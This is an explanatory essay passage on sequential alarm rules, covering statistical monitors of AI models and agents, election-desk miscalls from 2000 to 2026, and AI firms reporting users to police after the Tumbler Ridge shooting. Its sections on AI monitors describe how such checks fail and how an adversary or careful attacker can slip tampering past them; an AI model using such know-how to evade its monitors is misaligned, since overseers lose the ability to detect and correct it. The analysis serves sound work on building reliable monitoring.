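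With D at 0.5, going from one false alarm a year to one a century lengthens the delay only from about 18 hours to 27. A false alarm requires a run of misleading readings, and each extra unit on the threshold makes such a run about 2.7 times rarer but delays a true alarm by two hours. Better evidence helps even more, because doubling D halves the delay.

This advantage is smaller for large systems. An operator with 10,000 separate monitors that each raise one false alarm a century gets 100 false alarms a year. Limiting the whole system to one a century requires a delay of about 46 hours.

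The average time between false alarms also doesn't show what share of alarms are true. If the condition begins once a century and the monitor raises one false alarm a century, half of its alarms are false. Albert Shiryaev's procedure, from the early 1960s, deals with this by using a base rate, the chance that the condition begins in any given hour. At each check, the monitor slightly raises its probability that the condition has begun, to allow for a start in the past hour, and then updates it with the new reading. It declares when the probability passes a threshold. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) notes that a rule of this form has the shortest expected delay for a given level of false alarms.

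Shiryaev's procedure can directly use a threshold that an organisation has derived from the harm of each error. Suppose the condition has a 1 in 10,000 chance of beginning in any hour, D is 0.5, and the threshold is 99.5%. The likelihood ratio then has to reach about 2 million, and the delay is around 29 hours.

The related Shiryaev–Roberts procedure can be used when nobody can estimate how often the condition begins. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) explains that it has the shortest average detection delay when the condition begins long after monitoring started and after many false alarms. That makes it better suited to internal flags than to public declarations, since few organisations could survive many false declarations.

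### When the model of normal behaviour is wrong

Extra protection against false alarms adds little delay only if the monitor has an accurate model of how the readings behave before and after the condition begins, the condition lasts long enough for evidence to build up, and the readings are independent, so that each one adds new information.

Suppose hourly readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The monitor is designed for readings that average 0 normally and 1 once the condition has begun, so D is 0.5. The table uses a standard approximation to show how the time between false alarms changes if the normal average is actually higher than 0.

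| True average of normal readings | Threshold set for one false alarm a year | Threshold set for one a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0, as assumed | 6 years | 640 years |
| 0.25 | 54 days | 18 months |
| 0.5 | 4 days | 9 days |

If the assumption is right, false alarms are rarer than the target rate, because the threshold of ln γ is cautious. But if normal readings have drifted halfway to the monitor's danger level, the score no longer tends to fall back to zero, false alarms occur every few days, and raising the threshold hardly helps. If the averages are right but a fault in the data feed delivers every reading twice, the monitor counts the same evidence twice, and a threshold meant for one false alarm a year produces one every three or four weeks.

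AI systems are especially likely to violate these assumptions. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues for using such alarms on deployed models, but suggests they look for changes in how each interaction depends on earlier ones, since the interactions are not independent. It also cites work on groups of AI agents that learn and drift, so a fixed description of their normal behaviour may be inadequate.

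Itkin's study measures how far a real monitor falls short of the theory. It treats the moment when a language model starts to make things up as the beginning of a condition, and tests detectors on 2,700 texts, 943 of which contain invented material. The detectors use 33 measurements for every token (a word or part of a word). With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula gives a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught less than a third of cases, and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. A CUSUM built on the wrong assumption that all 33 measurements follow bell curves took about 41 tokens.

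Most of the shortfall came from the score the detectors computed from the measurements. In theory each token supplied 3.5 units of evidence, but the learned score captured only 0.78. Recalibrating the detectors' confidence could not change this, because rescaling every score does not affect how well the scores separate invented text from sound text.

One false alarm per 100 tokens is far too many for a monitor that makes public declarations. Texts in the study averaged about 120 tokens, so if false alarms were independent, about 70% of sound texts would trigger at least one. Itkin calculates that limiting false alarms to 1% of texts would require a rate per token roughly 100 times lower. A developer who quotes a false-alarm rate should therefore say whether it is per reading, per case or per year.

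A monitor can also meet its false-alarm target and still miss the events it is meant to detect. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) points out that, for detectors that watch a model's reasoning, a change in the statistics of the text is not necessarily a mistake in the argument. Such a detector therefore needs examples in which people have marked the mistakes.

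Deliberate interference makes the problem even harder. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, study a system that has no prior information about what normal inputs look like, while an adversary adds other inputs. The system may abstain, with no penalty for abstaining on the adversary's inputs. They prove that in some problems, across a million inputs, an adversary can still force any such system to make at least 31 errors on average or to abstain on at least 500 normal inputs.

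### Calibrating on whole runs

When the model of normal behaviour is uncertain, engineers can instead set the threshold by running the complete monitor on past cases from beginning to end. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this for AI agents that carry out a task in several steps. After each step, a second model scores how well the task is going, and the monitor decides whether the run will fail and should be stopped. A false alarm stops a run that would have succeeded.

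Sadhuka and colleagues' method turns the scores so far into an estimated likelihood ratio. If the ratio were exact, Ville's inequality would give a threshold that keeps false alarms within the limit, but errors in the estimate can break that guarantee. They instead take past runs that succeeded and record the highest ratio each reached at any step. They then set the threshold so that only the permitted share of such runs would cross it, with a margin for the small sample. Using the highest ratio accounts for all the looks at once. The table gives their results on the HotpotQA question set with a false-alarm limit of 40%.

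| Method | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, stopping when it falls below 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated ratio with a threshold based on Ville's inequality | 84% | 41% |
| Raw score with a threshold from whole runs | 36% | 12% |
| Estimated ratio with a threshold from whole runs | 78% | 31% |

Recalibrating the raw scores did not reliably keep false alarms within the limit either. Calibration matches scores to how often runs with those scores succeed, but it does not limit how often a successful run gets a bad score at some point. The whole-run method met its limit throughout the tests, but a limit of 40% is suitable only for saving computing time. At a limit of 0.5%, with the same safety margin, the method would need about 1,700 successful past runs before it could stop any run.

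*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) shows that calibration can go badly wrong when it ignores how a monitor runs. ConfGuard protects AI agents that schedule maintenance for machines such as jet engines. One part checks each new prediction of an engine's remaining life against the recent predictions it has accepted. Remaining life should never rise, and it should fall by no more than one cycle per cycle of use. If tampering or a fault makes a prediction break this pattern by more than a set amount, the monitor passes the case to a person.

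The researchers wanted the monitoring system to pass on no more than 5% of readings from untampered engines. They first calibrated its threshold by treating each time window as a separate case. With that threshold, the version that compared each prediction with the last five accepted ones passed on 14.0% of untampered windows across 100 simulated test engines. For one engine in ten, the share was about a third or more.

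The windows overlapped heavily, since each covers 30 cycles and shares 29 of them with the next. The monitor's decisions also affected its later decisions. A rejected prediction doesn't enter the history, so if the engine's condition has changed, the monitor compares the next prediction with the same outdated values and may reject that too. Calibration on single windows had assumed that the monitor accepted every prediction.

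Arunkumar and colleagues then used conformal risk control. They ran the monitor over the whole recorded life of each calibration engine and widened the threshold until the average share of rejected windows was within the limit. The rejection rate fell from 14.0% to 3.4%. With a history of 30 predictions, the original threshold already met the limit, at 2.7%.

The wider threshold makes tampering easier to hide. In a simulation of engines run until they failed, whole-life calibration cut false alarms from 9.8% to 3.3%. But the share of healthy windows in which a careful attacker could trigger needless maintenance without detection rose from 7.6% to 12.3%. The guarantee also requires the calibration engines to resemble those in use. When the researchers calibrated on engines with smooth behaviour and tested on engines that switched between operating conditions, the average false alarm rate was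 4.0%, within the target, but one of the ten trials reached 6.1%.

ConfGuard's target suits a monitor that refers cases to a maintenance planner. A false alarm rate of 3.4% of windows still means three or four interruptions per untampered engine on average. If each alarm were a public declaration, the monitor could make a false one about nearly every engine and stay within its limit. Calibration for declarations should therefore count a whole run as an error if the monitor crosses the threshold even once, as Sadhuka and colleagues do.

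## Why election desks have made wrong calls

The networks miscalled Florida twice on election night in 2000, first for Gore and then for Bush. The two calls had largely different causes, which later inquiries explained in unusual detail.

### The Gore call

The Voter News Service (VNS), which supplied all the networks, polled voters as they left 45 Florida precincts and collected actual votes from a sample of 120 precincts. *How They Blew It* (Shepard, 2001) reports that at about 7:50 p.m. the VNS model put Gore 5.4 points ahead. VNS considered a race ready to call when a figure it called the critical value reached 2.6. Gore's was 3.2, and the screen read "Call."

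The critical value was probably the estimated lead divided by its standard error, because 2.58 standard errors correspond to 99.5% confidence. If so, the standard error was about 1.7 points. The true result was almost a tie, so the model was wrong by about 5.4 points, which should happen by chance about once in 1,500 calls. VNS had worked on about 900 contests since 1990, so chance could have caused an error that large. But the inquiries found several specific errors that were not included in the standard error.

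One source of error was the absentee vote. According to CBS News' *More Money Would Have Helped*, an account of VNS's internal report, VNS assumed that absentee ballots would make up 7.2% of the Florida vote, but they made up 12%. VNS also expected absentee voters to favour Bush by 22.4% more than election-day voters did, and the true figure was 23.7%. It had not polled Florida's absentee voters by telephone, largely because of the cost.

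The two mistakes together added about 1.2 points to Gore's estimated lead if those percentages describe Bush's lead, or about 2.5 points if they describe Bush's share of the vote. Removing either amount, with the standard error unchanged, would have brought the critical value below 2.6 and prevented the call. Even the larger amount is less than half of the total error.

VNS's model also selected the wrong past election, the 1998 race for governor, to compare with the incoming votes. Savaglio, the VNS director, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that a comparison with the 1996 presidential race would have prevented the call. As a safeguard, VNS checked its exit polls against real votes from the same precincts, but the first few precincts to report were unusual. They made the polls appear to understate Gore's support when the polls actually overstated it. Warren Mitofsky, who ran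 a joint desk for CBS and CNN, took the comparison as a reason to be more confident.

Shepard's article says experts agreed that the exit polls were not biased. But ABC later told Congress that the polls had overstated Gore's lead, and CBS found the same problem around Tampa. The networks had an interest in blaming the polls, but they also had more of the data, so their account is more convincing.

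At least three of ABC's analysts wanted to wait before calling Florida for Gore. One was Christopher Achen, a political scientist who had spent four days studying an earlier VNS failure. In 1996, exit polls had shown Dick Swett, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in New Hampshire, so far ahead that the networks called the race for him when voting ended, but the Republican, Bob Smith, won. Achen had worked out a rule of thumb to avoid a repeat. By that rule, it was too early to call Florida, and Achen put Gore's chances nearer 85% than 99%.

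With the same estimated lead, a probability of 85% implies a standard error of about 5.2 points, three times the one shown on the screen. At that probability, a call makes sense only if a false call is less than six times as bad as waiting. But NBC had called the state at 7:49, before VNS did, and the other networks and AP soon followed. ABC joined them on television at 8:02. Shepard attributes the decision to competitive pressure, and Achen regretted not having argued harder.

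Gore's lead began to shrink within ten minutes of ABC's call. Few people noticed, because analysts usually turn to other races after calling one. At 9:07, someone entered Gore's vote in Duval County as 43,023 instead of 4,302. Shepard blames a VNS operator, while AP told Congress that county officials made the mistake. The error came too late to cause the call, but AP said it might have retracted sooner if the error hadn't occurred.

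Kenneth Goldstein, another ABC analyst, spotted the problem by comparing Duval's presidential and Senate figures. They showed Gore surging while a Republican gained in the Senate race, and few people split their votes that way. According to CBS News' *Why Network Calls Were Wrong*, CBS had doubts by about 9:20 and withdrew its call at 9:54. AP followed at 9:59 and NBC at 10:16. The false call stood for about two hours.

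### The Bush call

At 2:10 a.m. on election night in 2000, Voter News Service (VNS) showed Bush about 50,000 votes ahead in Florida, with about 180,000 votes still to be counted. Gore needed almost 64% of those votes to catch up. Mitofsky later told Meyer, in *Glitch led to 'Bush wins' call*, "You can't make up 50,000 out of 180,000," but VNS's figures for both Bush's lead and the outstanding votes were badly wrong.

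Bush's reported lead in Florida in 2000 was wrong because of a faulty memory card from Precinct 216 in Volusia County, where 412 people had voted. The card credited Bush with 2,813 votes and Gore with minus 16,022. The correct counts were 22 for Bush and 193 for Gore, so the error inflated Bush's statewide lead by about 19,000 votes. The county's elections supervisor had found the error by 1:24 a.m., but the correction did not reach Voter News Service or the Associated Press until after the networks had made their calls.

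The estimate of outstanding votes was too low because turnout was higher than VNS had forecast. More than 359,000 votes were still uncounted, twice the estimate. The table shows how much each mistake mattered, with the true lead rounded to 30,000.

| | Bush's lead | Votes outstanding | Share Gore needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the desks saw it | 50,000 | 180,000 | 63.9% |
| With the right lead | 30,000 | 180,000 | 58.3% |
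| With the right number outstanding | 50,000 | 359,000 | 57.0% |
| With both right | 30,000 | 359,000 | 54.2% |

Gore could have won even 64% of the remaining votes. Many of them were in Broward and Palm Beach counties, both heavily Democratic, and he eventually won about 67% in Broward. A desk that checked where those votes were would have had reason to hesitate, even if it relied on the wrong totals.

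Fox called Florida and the presidency for Bush at 2:16. NBC and CBS followed within about a minute and ABC at 2:20, and CNN made the same call. Meanwhile, Bush's lead in AP's count fell from 47,854 votes at 2:12 to 30,513 at 2:16 and 15,359 at 2:22. By 3:12 it was 1,680, but NBC did not withdraw its call until 4:00.

In the meantime, Gore had conceded and then taken back his concession. Like Dingell, the media watchdog FAIR thinks the calls for Bush hurt Gore's image by making him look to many people like a "sore loser".

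AP's own vote count was only part of the reason it refused to call Florida for Bush. That count also contained the Volusia error, which came from the county's computer. AP also held back because its reporters and editors in Miami and Washington considered where the uncounted votes were, and believed that Gore still had a slim chance even if the VNS figures were right. Newspaper editors, already past their deadlines, telephoned AP to demand an explanation. At 3:11 AP sent them a note saying that the votes in Broward and Palm Beach could still change the lead.

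VNS did not call the state for Bush either. The networks thus went further than the organisation whose numbers they were using.

### What the reviewers found

VNS hired the Research Triangle Institute (RTI), a non-profit research organisation in North Carolina, to review its methods. RTI judged them generally sound and found no political bias, but it reported three faults in the way VNS turned data into decisions:

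- The uncertainty on the analysts' screens left out important sources of error, so the risk of a false call could be much higher than it appeared.
- The screens held so much complicated information that analysts could easily misread them.
- The rules for making a call were unsuitable for data that arrived continually.

RTI also pointed to the exit polls. Only 51% of the voters whom interviewers approached took part in 2000, down from 60% in 1992. If supporters of one party are more willing to answer, a larger sample doesn't remove the bias.

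RTI recommended a much simpler screen and a sequential decision rule. The advice was sound but would probably not have prevented the Gore call. A Pocock-type correction for ten looks raises the critical value from 2.6 to about 3.1, and Florida had reached 3.2. A stricter rule for more frequent looks might just have stopped the call, but the main problem was bias in the estimate, which a sequential rule that assumes an unbiased estimate can't correct.

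The missing sources of error mattered more. According to a question that Dingell later sent to VNS, Paul Biemer of RTI testified that the networks would have made neither Florida call if the screens had shown the full uncertainty. VNS declined to speculate. Biemer's claim is easy to accept for the Gore call, which a modest increase in the standard error would have prevented. It is less certain for the Bush call. A realistic range for the outstanding vote would have helped, but an ordinary margin of error does not cover errors such as a precinct reporting minus 16,022 votes.

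The other reviews focused on people. CBS asked Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a communication scholar, to join two of its executives in an inquiry. According to Next TV's *Coulda, shoulda*, Jamieson thought the underlying problem was overconfidence in the networks' systems. CNN's outside panel was harsher and described "a collective drag race on the crowded highway of democracy", as PBS (2001) reported.

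The panel also criticised the networks for pooling their data to save money and then competing to interpret it first. Philip Meyer, a journalism professor, had warned in 1991 that if a shared exit poll was wrong, every network would be wrong.

### The reforms and their cost

All the networks promised to wait until every polling place in a state had closed before calling it. Their other reforms differed, and two seem to conflict. CBS decided to move its decision desk into the election studio so analysts would hear what reporters were learning. ABC decided to isolate its analysts further so that rivals' calls would not influence them.

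Both ideas make sense because they concern different information. A reporter at the Volusia election office might have learned about the faulty card before 2 a.m. and given the desk something new. A rival's call adds almost nothing if the rival is using the same data.

According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce record, CNN said it would no longer project a winner when the count showed a margin below 1%, even if officials had reported all the ballots. It also decided to pay for a second source of precinct data in close states and to make calls from exit polls alone only when the lead was large. CNN estimated that these standards would have prevented both Florida calls and delayed its calls in ten other states by at least 30 minutes.

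CNN's new rules would have delayed calls in ten states by at least five hours in total and prevented two false calls. With the minimum delay, the rules would be worthwhile if a false call was worse than two and a half hours of waiting in one state. But the rules would also have stopped CNN from projecting Iowa, New Mexico, Oregon and Wisconsin at all, because those states finished with margins below 1%. CNN also wrote the rules after seeing what went wrong in Florida, so they might not have covered the next failure.

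VNS promised larger exit polls, better estimates of absentee voting and tighter quality control. It also planned to add AP's vote count to its system as a second source. On election night, ABC had mistakenly believed that VNS was already using AP's count. The rebuilt system failed in the 2002 midterms, and its owners closed VNS in early 2003.

### Correct calls that came too early

One of the two correct calls that CBS withdrew in 2000 was in Washington State. At 12:54 a.m. the network projected that the Democrat Maria Cantwell would beat Senator Slade Gorton. About half of the state's voters used absentee ballots, and the desk wrongly assumed that officials had already counted half of those ballots.

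Its polls also overstated Cantwell's lead. The exit poll put her 13 points ahead among people who voted in person, when her true lead was five or six. A telephone poll showed absentee voters evenly split, but they favoured Gorton by about six points. Because the two groups were about the same size, the polls implied an overall lead of 6.5 points, but the race was almost tied and Cantwell won by 2,229 votes.

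CBS News rightly listed this call among its errors that night. Whether a desk called a race too early depends on the evidence it had at the time, even if the outcome later shows that the call was correct.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Arizona in 2020. Fox News called the state for Joe Biden at 11:20 p.m. Eastern time, when he led by 8.5 points with an estimated 73% of the vote counted. Donald Trump needed about 61% of the remaining votes to win and got about 59%, so Biden carried the state by 10,457 votes, or 0.3 points.

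Arnon Mishkin, who ran Fox's desk and had been one of its analysts in 2000, defended the call on air. Many of the remaining ballots had come by mail, and Fox's voter survey showed Biden ahead among mail voters. Mishkin said Fox was four standard deviations from being wrong. Chris Stirewalt, then Fox's politics editor, later told a congressional committee that the survey had worked well and that everyone on the desk had agreed to the call. Their strongest point is that they judged Trump unlikely to catch up, and he did not.

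AP made the same call at 2:51 a.m., but it used the same voter survey as Fox, under a different name. The main networks that relied on a different supplier, Edison Research, waited until 12 November. AP had its own analysts and vote count, so its agreement with Fox is some support for the call, but weaker support than agreement from a desk with separate evidence.

Critics reply that Fox was lucky. Nate Cohn, an election analyst at The New York Times, has argued that Fox should not have made the call, even though it turned out to be correct. The late-counted mail ballots that Trussler blames were much better for Trump than those counted first.

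Mishkin's own figure supports the critics. If Fox's forecast was four standard deviations from a Trump win and the result was almost a tie, then the forecast was wrong by nearly four standard deviations. If the error estimates were accurate, a miss that large should happen in fewer than one call in 1,000. This may have been one of those rare misses, on a night when voting habits had changed sharply, but it is much more likely that Fox underestimated its error.

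Fox's 11:20 call of Arizona for Biden was correct but probably premature by a 99.5% standard, even though Biden may well have been the clear favourite by then. A desk that made 200 calls with a true confidence of 95% would get about ten wrong, compared with one at 99.5%, and most of its calls would look as successful as Arizona. Comparing each forecast's error with the error the desk expected reveals this overconfidence much sooner than counting wrong calls.

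### The price of caution in 2024 and 2026

In 2024 Decision Desk HQ declared Trump the winner of the presidential election at 1:22 a.m. Eastern time. Fox News followed within half an hour, but most other organisations waited until about 5:30. The early call was right, so waiting prevented no errors that night and delayed their calls by about four hours.

Whether the wait was reasonable depends on how sure the slower desks were. Suppose four more hours of counting would have exposed any mistake. A desk that was 99% sure at 1:22 should wait if a false call is more than 99 times as bad as the delay. At 99.9% the ratio rises to 999. The first ratio is easy to defend, and perhaps the second, because false calls caused confusion in 2000, while a delay did little harm when most Americans were asleep and the new president would not take office for eleven weeks.

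Staying silent can also do harm. Trump claimed victory in a speech at about 2:30 a.m., so many viewers heard the result from a candidate before their usual news source confirmed it. This did little harm because the claim was true, but if it had been false, a desk with strong evidence would have had much more reason to speak quickly.

The same company was early again in the 2026 midterms, projecting a Democratic House majority at 9:21 p.m. Eastern on election night, when people in California could still vote for more than an hour and a half (Griffing, 2026, *Decision Desk HQ Calls House for Democrats*). The projection was correct. CBS News' *These House and Senate midterm races don't have winners yet* (2026) describes sizable Democratic majorities in both chambers, although some races were still open. AP could not have called the House that early because it adds up the winners of individual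 races.

The fast and slow approaches both seem to have avoided a major error in the November 2026 midterms. No retraction had attracted notice by early December, although one in a minor race could easily have been missed. Some desks were still waiting well after the vote, and Political Wire's *Midterm Prediction Contest Update* (2026) counted four uncalled House races on 22 November.

Earlier in the year, Decision Desk HQ called a Democratic primary in New Jersey's 11th District for Tom Malinowski, a former congressman, and withdrew the call hours later. With about 95% of the vote in, Analilia Mejia led by fewer than 500 votes. The company said in a statement, quoted in Mediaite's *Decision Desk HQ RETRACTS New Jersey Democratic Primary Call as Race Tightens*, that Mejia was winning new batches of votes in Morris County by 20 to 30 points. This was a 65-point swing from the county's absentee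 ballots.

### Four kinds of cause

These failures have four main causes, and most of the calls involved more than one. The table includes Arizona because the evidence for that call was probably too weak, even though the call was correct. A dash means there is no clear evidence of that cause.

| Call | Bad input | Understated model error | Shared sources | Pressure to be first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
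| New Hampshire Senate, 1996 | – | Exit polls overstated Swett's lead | All the networks used VNS | – |
| Florida for Gore, 2000 | – | Absentee votes, wrong past race, unusual first precincts | All used VNS | ABC overrode its doubters |
| Florida for Bush, 2000 | Volusia's negative votes | Outstanding votes at half the true number | All the networks used VNS | Networks called within minutes of each other |
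| California's 21st District, 2018 | – | Far more late-counted votes than usual | – | – |
| Arizona, 2020 | – | Late mail ballots favoured Trump | Fox and AP used the same survey | – |
| New Jersey's 11th District, 2026 | – | Election-day voters differed from absentee voters | – | – |

Every row of the table involves understated model error, and in four of the six the problem came from ballots that differed from earlier ones in how or when people cast them. In California's 21st District, for example, AP declared the Republican, David Valadao, the winner on election night in 2018 and retracted the call almost three weeks later, after the Democrat, TJ Cox, took the lead. David Scott of AP told the Los Angeles Times (2018) that California had usually counted about 25% of its vote after election day, or closer to 30% in 2016. In 2018 it counted 41%, and late votes in the state tend to favour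 Democrats.

Election desks have known since at least 2000 that voters can change their habits, but that has not prevented wrong calls. Voter News Service had circulated memos and spreadsheets on absentee voting before that year's election in Florida. A desk needs to include the chance of such a change in the margin of error itself. Past elections give only a rough idea of how much to add, so in close races it is safer to find out which ballots remain uncounted.

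Bad input is the easiest cause to guard against. The software could have rejected Precinct 216 automatically, because no candidate can receive a negative number of votes and 585 registered voters can't cast 2,813 ballots for Bush. A typing error such as the one in Duval County is harder to catch, since 43,023 is a possible total for a large county, but comparing it with past results or other races on the same ballot would have shown that it was suspicious.

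When election desks share a data source, false calls look less likely than they are. If six desks each make a false call once in 200 races and their errors are independent, all six will make a false call in the same race about once in 64 trillion races. If all six rely on one data service, this could happen nearly as often as once in 200. In 2000, Fox required its four analysts to agree before a call, but all four used the same VNS figures, so the rule protected against a careless analyst but did little about faulty data.

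Pressure to be first is the hardest cause to measure. The networks called Florida for Bush within minutes of each other, which suggests imitation, but desks that received the same misleading numbers at the same time could also have made the same call independently. Mitofsky said he would have made the call without hearing anybody else's. The Gore call is better evidence of pressure, because ABC's doubters wrote down or voiced their objections before the result was known, and the network still made the call after its rivals had.

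Hasty calls also predate television projections. In 1948 the Chicago Daily Tribune printed the headline "Dewey Defeats Truman". *Occupational hazards of live television* (The News Media & The Law, 2001) discusses this mistake alongside the reversals of 2000. A printers' strike had forced the paper to go to press early, when few results were in, and the opinion polls had favoured Dewey. The paper's deadline set the time of the declaration, whether or not enough results would be in by then.

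## When AI monitors report people to the authorities

An AI company that reports a user to the police may never learn whether the user was dangerous, whereas an election desk learns within weeks whether its call was right. If the company doesn't report the user, it may find out only after an attack, as OpenAI did in February 2026.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. According to a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026), the company banned the account but did not refer it to the police because reviewers did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold required.

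According to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it.

On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed eight people, five of them students, in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

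By then OpenAI had already loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before the company refers an account, and experts in mental health and behaviour help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary states in the letter that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria if it found it today. If so, the monitor and the reviewers had enough evidence at the time, and the threshold kept the company from reporting the account. But the statement is hard to check, and O'Leary made it knowing what the user had gone on to do, two days after Canadian ministers demanded action at a meeting.

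The word "imminent" may have mattered more than "credible". The attack came about eight months after the ban, which is not imminent in any ordinary sense. Even a reviewer who had foreseen it exactly could have applied the old rule correctly and made no referral. Requiring imminence makes sense if the company can keep watching and report later, but banning the account cut off further evidence from it, so the company lost most of the value of waiting to report.

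Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Local police had visited the shooter's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. A referral might have changed nothing, since the police had already had chances to intervene. But the police also knew about this history and OpenAI's reviewers did not, so the chats might have looked much more serious to the police.

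### Lawsuits, laws and referral numbers since the shooting

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). By September, the company faced 37 lawsuits in California over the shooting (OECD, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Alleged Role in Deadly Canadian School Shooting*). British Columbia's government then filed its own lawsuit, alleging that OpenAI's review team recommended a referral and that management refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). This goes further than the newspaper account, in which only some employees wanted a referral, and no court had tested the allegation at the time of filing. OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss dozens of the other claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia.

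The chats would settle much of this. The province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce information about them, and the company challenged the order in court, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026). OpenAI has since lost a dispute over the records, according to the headline of Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

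Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. It would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026)). British Columbia's attorney general said the bill fell short of what the province wanted, and later asked for a change to the Criminal Code as well (The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026)). The federal AI minister had earlier said that Canadians expect companies to escalate credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way" (Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026)). These terms don't specify how confident a reviewer should be before calling the police.

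OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's current process. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They send the more serious cases to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria, and the company notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". That wording is almost the same as before the shooting, but OpenAI has changed what reviewers may accept as evidence of the risk.

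OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to reports of two cases.

In one case, a 25-year-old Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today report, OpenAI alerted the FBI, and federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff. Officers checked on the woman and learned that he had been harassing her for weeks and that she had kept screenshots. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated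 stalking and written threats to kill, and received eight years' probation under a deal that spared him prison and a felony conviction.

The other case is less clear. Brazilian police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before a court released him with an electronic tag and banned him from approaching the boy. He denies guilt. His lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over the farmer's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The Florida file also lacked the replies, but the woman's screenshots supplied independent evidence. Without such evidence, the missing replies matter a great deal, because a violent sentence can read very differently if the chatbot had proposed a crime story.

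Other companies also make referrals. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's blog post, counts two conversations that Anthropic reported to police within six weeks and finds no published threshold for either. In one, a user had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. A company judging a threat to its own staff has an obvious reason to set the threshold low, which is a good argument for writing it down beforehand.

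### How low the threshold should be

The case for a lower threshold is partly that eight deaths are far worse than an unnecessary visit from the police. The police can also check a report against records that the company lacks. On this view, a referral is another stage of review, so the company doesn't need to be nearly certain before making one.

That argument depends on the police treating a referral as a lead. At Kenwood High School, officers handcuffed a student over an alert that safety staff had already cancelled. The harm from a false referral therefore depends heavily on how local authorities respond, and a company in San Francisco can hardly control that when it reports people in dozens of countries. The calculation should give 54 days in a cell more weight than a quiet conversation on a doorstep.

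Monitoring also reduces the privacy of people whom the company never reports. Staff have to read private conversations to find the few that matter, and a lower threshold usually means they read more. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and against the distress that needless police contact causes to individuals and families.

People in distress may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it could report them to the police. Nobody seems to have measured this for chatbots, but there is some evidence from therapy. Griffin Edwards's *Doing Their Duty* (2014) compared American states that adopted laws requiring therapists to warn people whom a patient had threatened. Edwards estimated that these laws raised homicides by 5%, possibly because some patients avoided treatment or hid their intentions. This finding should be treated with caution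 because it is surprising and comes from comparing states rather than from an experiment. A chatbot is also a much weaker form of help than a therapist. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that more reporting always reduces violence.

In August 2025, OpenAI distinguished between threats to others and self-harm. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* quotes the rule it announced, which let reviewers refer a case that posed "an imminent danger to others". The company said at the time that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because of the private nature of ChatGPT conversations. In those cases, a police visit might frighten the person at risk away from help, so the trade-off is different from the one in a threat against a stranger.

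### The base rate among hundreds of millions of users

Violence is so rare among chatbot users that even careful reviewers would make many wrong referrals. O'Leary's letter mentions hundreds of millions of users. The other figures in this example are assumptions, chosen to show how the sum works:

- The service has 500 million users.
- In a given year, one user in a million is planning serious violence.
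- The automated system flags 90% of those users and 0.1% of the rest.
- Reviewers refer 90% of the dangerous users they see and 1% of the harmless ones.

The automated system flags 450 dangerous users and about 500,000 harmless ones. Reviewers then refer 405 of the dangerous users and 5,000 of the harmless ones, so about 7.5% of the people referred are dangerous. This percentage depends strongly on the assumed share of dangerous users in the population.

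| Assumed share of users planning violence | Correct referrals | Wrong referrals | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 41 | 5,000 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1 million | 405 | 5,000 | 7.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4,050 | 5,000 | 45% |

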